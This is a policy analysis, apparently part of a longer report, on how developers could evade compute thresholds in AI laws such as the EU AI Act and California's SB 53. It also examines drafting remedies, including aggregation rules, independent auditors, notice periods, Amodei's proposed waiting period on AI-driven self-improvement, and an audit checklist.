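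The necessary reporting would require governments to cooperate, and only part of it exists. A developer that owns its data centres would also have no outside provider to report it. Spreading training across distant sites could make detection harder in future. However, the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite involved models of at most a billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the approach works for the largest models.

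Erben and colleagues describe several checks that do not depend entirely on cloud companies. Regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and compare a compute estimate based on hardware use with one based on the model's size and training data. They could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That last check would also flag honest developers that had used distillation or found a more efficient method, so regulators could use it to justify questioning a developer but not accusing one.

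Moving the hardware abroad does not change the compute total either. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of that market, but it would lose its European customers. Enforcement is difficult in practice because the Commission may need another government's help to examine a foreign data centre.

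### Ordinary engineering and deliberate avoidance

Most of these techniques have uses unrelated to regulation. Developers distil models because smaller ones run faster and cost less. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. Some developers routinely average versions of a model saved during training. DistilBERT appeared years before the AI Act, so a developer's motive can't be inferred from its use of distillation alone.

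A counting rule has the advantage of not depending on motive. If the law counts the compute used to train a teacher model, the total is the same whether the developer wanted a cheaper product or fewer duties. Intent matters more when a developer conceals work that the law already counts, for example by reporting three stages of one model as three unrelated projects, which has no engineering purpose.

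None of these five works documents a developer deliberately arranging its training to stay below a legal compute threshold. They mostly examine what the rules would allow or how regulators could check compliance, so the lack of a documented case does not show that it has never happened. Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as an example of incomplete cost accounting and do not claim that its developer was avoiding a threshold. Erben and colleagues found no evidence that combining models was becoming a common way around thresholds, but they wrote before the EU's duties took effect.

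### Small developers

The main objection to counting all upstream compute is that it would cover people who had done very little training themselves. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model. If inherited compute always counted, a university group that downloaded the model and fine-tuned it on a single machine would be above the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models at the end of 2024.

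Under the Commission's one-third test, such groups would not become providers until they had used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on the Meta model. Casper and colleagues would instead exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others. They argue that the compute behind these resources is often impossible to trace and that anyone can already use them.

Under their rule, the company that trained the teacher in the earlier example would have a total of 3.6 × 10^25. A small developer that downloaded the same teacher, generated the data and trained an identical student would have a total of only 6 × 10^24. The two students would be equally dangerous, but regulating the small developer would achieve less because the more powerful teacher was already available to everyone.

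That reply is weaker if the small developer adds a dangerous ability that the open model lacked. Casper and colleagues therefore say regulators may want a separate threshold for modifying open models that already exceed the main one. SB 1047 would have set one at 3 × 10^25 operations. At Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, that much compute would cost roughly $30 million, far more than most small developers could afford. But a cheaper modification could still add a dangerous ability, and measuring compute would not detect it.

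## Drafting a threshold rule that is hard to avoid

A developer can stay below a threshold by relabelling a model, choosing a favourable estimate or dividing the work. No single clause stops all three, so a drafter has to combine several, each of which places some burden on honest developers and has its own weakness.

### Adding up related companies and projects

Two affiliated companies can each stay below a threshold that they would exceed if counted together. SB 53's affiliates rule prevents this for revenue but not for compute.

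Extending the revenue rule to compute would be too broad. If an investment fund controls two unrelated start-ups that each train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, their total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed California's threshold, even though neither model does. A better clause would add up compute only where the work is connected, for example where one model starts from the other's weights or learns from its outputs. The main drawback is that affiliates would have to exchange training records.

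The clause must also state which parts of a project count. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could hide much of their work if a law counted only complete training runs or ignored computation that they had to repeat.

Rules based on control also have a gap. A cloud company that owns 40% of a developer and supplies all its chips may not legally control it, so the two could work on the same project and still be counted separately. The European Commission's rule on work done on a provider's behalf closes part of this gap.

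### Looking past the form of an arrangement

Drafters cannot list every way of avoiding a threshold in advance, so some laws include a general clause covering the purpose or substance of an arrangement. American merger rules, for example, disregard any device that companies use to avoid notifying the government of a deal, and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. This is milder than the ban on structuring cash deposits, because the main consequence is that the companies have to file after all.

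Versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a narrower clause. It required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The clause addressed who would pay after a violation, and would not have extended the law to models below the compute threshold.

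A test based on purpose is hard to enforce when developers have ordinary reasons to train smaller models. European procurement law instead bars public bodies from dividing a contract if doing so escapes the rules, unless they have objective reasons, so authorities need not prove intent. A similar AI clause could let a regulator treat divided work as one project unless the developer showed a substantial engineering reason for the division. Showing that the division made the resulting model less dangerous would also be enough, which would protect developers who exercise real restraint.

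Developers would have to document their reasons for routine decisions and could not be certain that a regulator would accept them. The clause would work best against artificial divisions, such as reporting three stages of one model as three projects. It would do little about distillation, which nearly always has an engineering reason, so useful techniques like this need explicit counting rules.

### Duties that rise in steps or smoothly

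Smaller jumps in cost give developers less reason to hold back. New York's two levels of duty are a simple example.

In the earlier example, crossing the threshold cost $5 million, and developers shrank plans of up to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below 10^25. Suppose a legislature instead introduced the duties in five widely spaced steps, each costing $1 million. Developers would then shrink only plans that exceeded a step by up to 11%. On a logarithmic scale, the five ranges together would be more than twice as wide as the original one, so more developers would shrink their plans, but by much less. If planned runs were spread evenly over that scale, the total loss from these cuts would fall by about 55%.

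Some duties, such as a fee or the number of hours of outside testing, can increase gradually, but others, such as two-person authorisation, cannot. Adding steps also creates more thresholds to check and argue about. If the most expensive consequence, usually a delayed release, still takes effect at a single step, developers keep most of their incentive to stay below that step.

### A power to designate models below the line

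The European Commission, unlike California's regulators, can designate models below the threshold, which lets it cover dangerous models that need little compute. This power creates uncertainty for developers of harmless models, but published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of reply can reduce that uncertainty.

A regulator can designate only models it knows about. A legislature could therefore require developers to register any model above a tenth of the main threshold and report its compute, the models it came from and its intended use. Few developers would shrink a model to avoid such a light requirement. The register would still miss models that become dangerous through tools or extra run-time computation, and if the regulator never used its power to designate models, developers would soon stop planning for it.

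### Testers whom the developer does not choose or pay

A developer that hires its own testers can replace those who report unwelcome results. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but an independence requirement does not by itself stop a company from looking for a lenient auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard terms to prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

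Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is a central fund like Gujarat's. A regulator could collect a fee from every covered developer, assign the testers, and pay them from the fund.

More outsiders would then have access to valuable weights, and few teams are qualified to do the work. Even honest testers are also limited in what they can find. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. A statute can therefore provide impartial testers sooner than it can provide testers able to detect a company's determined efforts to deceive them.

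### Notice and reasons for changing a threshold

ARI, an American advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" safety promises in the past two years. The public record supports "walked back" better than "worked around", which implies a motive. But the changes developers made just before a release are enough to justify a rule on timing.

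Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. A stronger clause might require 60 days' notice before a looser version took effect, and keep the old version in force for models already in training. Stricter changes could apply immediately.

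Under this clause, a developer that discovered a safeguard was useless would have to keep it for two more months. The notice period would also have to cover new interpretations. Otherwise a company could announce on release day what an ambiguous condition meant, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Scheduled revision

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature annual recommendations on the state's definitions, but the legislature doesn't have to act on them. A legislature could instead let the recommended figure take effect unless lawmakers voted to reject it, though this would give officials more power over who is subject to the law.

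Developers may also delay training runs until a scheduled increase in the threshold. If the threshold were due to rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 January, a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 in November could avoid the law by waiting two months. Announcing increases at short notice would limit this, but it would also give honest developers less time to plan.

The review must be able to change what the threshold measures as well as the number it is set at. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that even if a highly competent regulator updated a compute threshold regularly, it could still become a worse measure of danger, because developers increasingly improve models in ways that use little training compute.

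### Regulating the model, the model family or the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly avoid this problem by regulating large developers instead of particular models. The law would cover a company that, for example, spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. They point out that American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They estimate that five to ten American firms are developing frontier AI.

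They argue in part that compute thresholds failed to cover capable models soon after legislators proposed them. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

They also expect compute to become harder to count. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count as training. A covered model might also discover a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a smaller model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the smaller model is also covered, and whether any models it helps design are too. States could answer these questions differently, and regulators might spend their time auditing training records with little gain in safety.

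Ball and Ramakrishnan think too little is known about how to recognise and measure dangerous abilities for a law to name them directly. In their view, one purpose of regulation is to gather that knowledge before the dangers are clear. Some risks, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an insider, also concern the company as a whole.

These arguments are strongest for the biggest developers, which could not cut their spending below a threshold and stay competitive. They are weaker for a small company with an efficient method, which might build a dangerous model while spending too little to come under the law. A developer that expected to spend $1.1 billion in a year could also get under a $1 billion annual threshold by postponing a purchase of chips until January or assigning some researchers to another division. And a company whose spending fell could leave the regime while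 people were still using its dangerous model, so the law would need to keep the duties in force for as long as the model remained available.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to replace every other kind. A model family, meaning a model and everything its developer fine-tunes, distils or merges from it, is a useful intermediate unit. Before its March 2026 amendments, New York's RAISE Act moved in this direction by covering distilled models.

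| What the law covers | Avoidance it makes harder | Avoidance it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Moving the model to a subsidiary | Small successive versions, distillation, efficient training | Repeated disputes about what to count |
| A model family | Renaming, small successive versions, distillation | Presenting a related model as a new family | Tracing each model's origins and exempting weak descendants |
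| The whole company | Dividing work among its own models | Moving a project to an independent firm, shifting spending between years | Including harmless models unless the duties depend on danger |

A drafter can combine rules for companies, model families and individual models. Company size could determine who has to keep records, secure the premises and report incidents. The duty to maintain safeguards could apply to a model family, and tests of individual models could determine how strong those safeguards must be.

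The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, gives a reason to apply the less burdensome duties to more companies. It describes the law as a "trust but verify" system, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, so when a company is exempt, the state loses information as well as safeguards. Many developers could file incident reports, which take little work, while detailed frameworks and audits could remain limited to the largest. The choice of which companies to cover also matters outside California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar systems.

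Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in how threshold rules are drafted. Ball, who was on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is at Anthropic.

### Clear lines and vague standards

Developers can easily plan around a published threshold. A ban on "unacceptable risk" avoids that problem, but to enforce it a regulator has to show that the risk is unacceptable, and the developer has most of the evidence.

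American practice in 2026 may have shown the drawbacks of leaving a standard too open. In August, ARI (2026) claimed that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the criteria would have been hard to avoid, but developers could not have known how to meet them. A company whose model was blocked also could not have told whether a competitor was treated the same way.

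Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but doubts that any process can remove contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is immature. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are more pessimistic. According to Common Dreams (2026), they argued that regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval might only let dangerous work continue with official approval.

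Their objection is a good reason not to rely on a standard alone. A law can instead use a clear threshold to decide who bears the burden of proof. The developer must show that a model above the threshold does not need the safeguards, and the regulator must show that a model below it does. The European Union's system of presumption and designation comes close to this. Such a system still produces disputes, and early decisions will rest on weak evidence. But if the regulator publishes its reasons, each decision makes the standard clearer for the next developer.

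### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. In the passage Lifland quotes, the limit would bar the use of a "frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

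The phrase "significantly greater" needs a baseline. Suppose an agency measures capability on an index, treats a 10-point gain as significant and imposes a 75-day wait. A developer starts with a model that scores 100 and has already completed the wait. Every 30 days, it finishes a new model that scores four points higher than the last.

| Day finished | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the last model that served a wait | Result under the second comparison |
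|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 104 | 4 | 4 | Available immediately |
| 60 | 108 | 4 | 8 | Available immediately |
| 90 | 112 | 4 | 12 | Waits until day 165 |
| 120 | 116 | 4 | 16 | Waits until day 195 |
| 150 | 120 | 4 | 20 | Waits until day 225 |

If the law compares each model with the previous one, the waiting period never applies to any of them. By day 150, the developer can use a model 20 points better than the original to design the next. If the law instead compares each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, only the first two models are exempt. Anthropic's policy before February 2026 used a similar cumulative comparison to decide when a new model needed a full assessment.

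Another gap appears on day 165, when the 112-point model finishes its wait and becomes the new baseline. The models that score 116 and 120 are then only four and eight points ahead, so a carelessly worded law would release them after waits of 45 and 15 days, respectively. The law should require the full wait for each model, and should also delay any model at least as capable as one still waiting.

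An average score can also hide a large gain in one skill. If the index averages five skills and a model improves by 30 points in AI research but not at all in the others, its index rises by only six. A large gain in any research skill should therefore be enough to require a wait. Perplexity alone would be a poor measure because it misses improvements in reasoning. The agency should test the model with the tools, running time and number of cooperating agents that the company's researchers would use.

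The law has to specify when the wait begins. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a shorter wait that Anthropic has adopted, which covers the first 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". But a long training run produces usable copies before it ends. A statute should therefore ban research use as soon as any copy passes the threshold, and start counting the days only when the developer has fixed the weights and notified the agency. It should also define "frontier", because if the word refers to the whole industry, a company whose new model is far better than its last but still behind a competitor's might not have to wait.

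The definition of research use should cover generating training data and grading another model's answers, as well as writing code. Otherwise, a developer could use a 112-point model that is still in its waiting period to train a smaller model that scores 109, below the threshold, and use the smaller model immediately. Models distilled from a waiting model should be subject to the same wait. The exemption for safety work should require a log of what the model did, because a better method of training a model to follow instructions may also make it more capable.

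Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Brundage and colleagues offer one possible definition, calling a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Affiliates and contractors would have to follow the same rule. A model already on sale raises a harder problem, because its developer may not know which customers are using it for AI research.

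Even with a good baseline, a gain of 9.9 points would require no wait, while a gain of 10 would require a 75-day wait. The wait could instead increase by five days for each point above the baseline, up to 90 days. A four-point gain would require 20 days and a 12-point gain 60. Developers would have less reason to stop just short of 10 points, but they would need permission for minor updates and would have a reason to dispute every point.

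Several of the other clauses fit the proposal easily. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test frontier models, so these testers could measure the gain instead of the developer doing it. The rule could also let the agency impose a wait on a model below the threshold, and require the agency to give notice and reasons before shortening the waiting period.

These clauses would make the wait harder to avoid, but it might still be too short. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He assumes the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, so a rule that exempted small steps would achieve less. He estimates that Anthropic's 14-day version would cause a delay of about two weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed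 limit’ on AI*, Amodei has said the company may lengthen its wait.

Common Dreams quoted Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, as saying that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked many of the principles but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He said the only federal bill the company had supported did none of what the essay describes.

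### An audit list for an outside reviewer

The reviewer should request dated originals, because a summary written after a dispute begins may leave out the reasons people had at the time.

| Question | Records to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked on the model? | Ownership charts, cloud contracts, research agreements | An affiliate or contractor did work that appears in no total |
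| How much compute did it use? | Chip logs, and a separate estimate from parameters and tokens | The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the developer reported the lower |
| Where did its abilities come from? | Parent weights, teacher models, synthetic data, merged versions | The developer cannot account for a large gain |
| Why did the plan change? | Training plans and budgets from before and after legal advice | The run shrank or split after the advice, with no technical reason |
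| Which models did staff use internally? | A dated list of models and saved copies, with their uses | A capable model was in use before anyone assessed it |
| What was the baseline for comparison? | Scores for every model since the last full assessment | Each step looks small, but the total is large |
| How hard did the testers try? | Prompts, tools, refusals, running time, staff hours | The company put more effort into its advertised results than into its safety tests |
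| Did they report every result? | All runs, including repeated and discarded ones | Testers repeated only the tests with high scores |
| Who controlled the testers? | Contracts, payments, publication rights, earlier drafts | The developer could replace the testers or remove their findings |
| Who made the decision? | The signed decision, internal objections, bonus terms | The person who decided would have answered for a delay |
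| Did the rule change? | Every version of the framework, with dated interpretations | A looser reading appeared just before a release |
| Did the danger fall? | A repeat test by an outside team with full access | The label changed, but the model's abilities did not |
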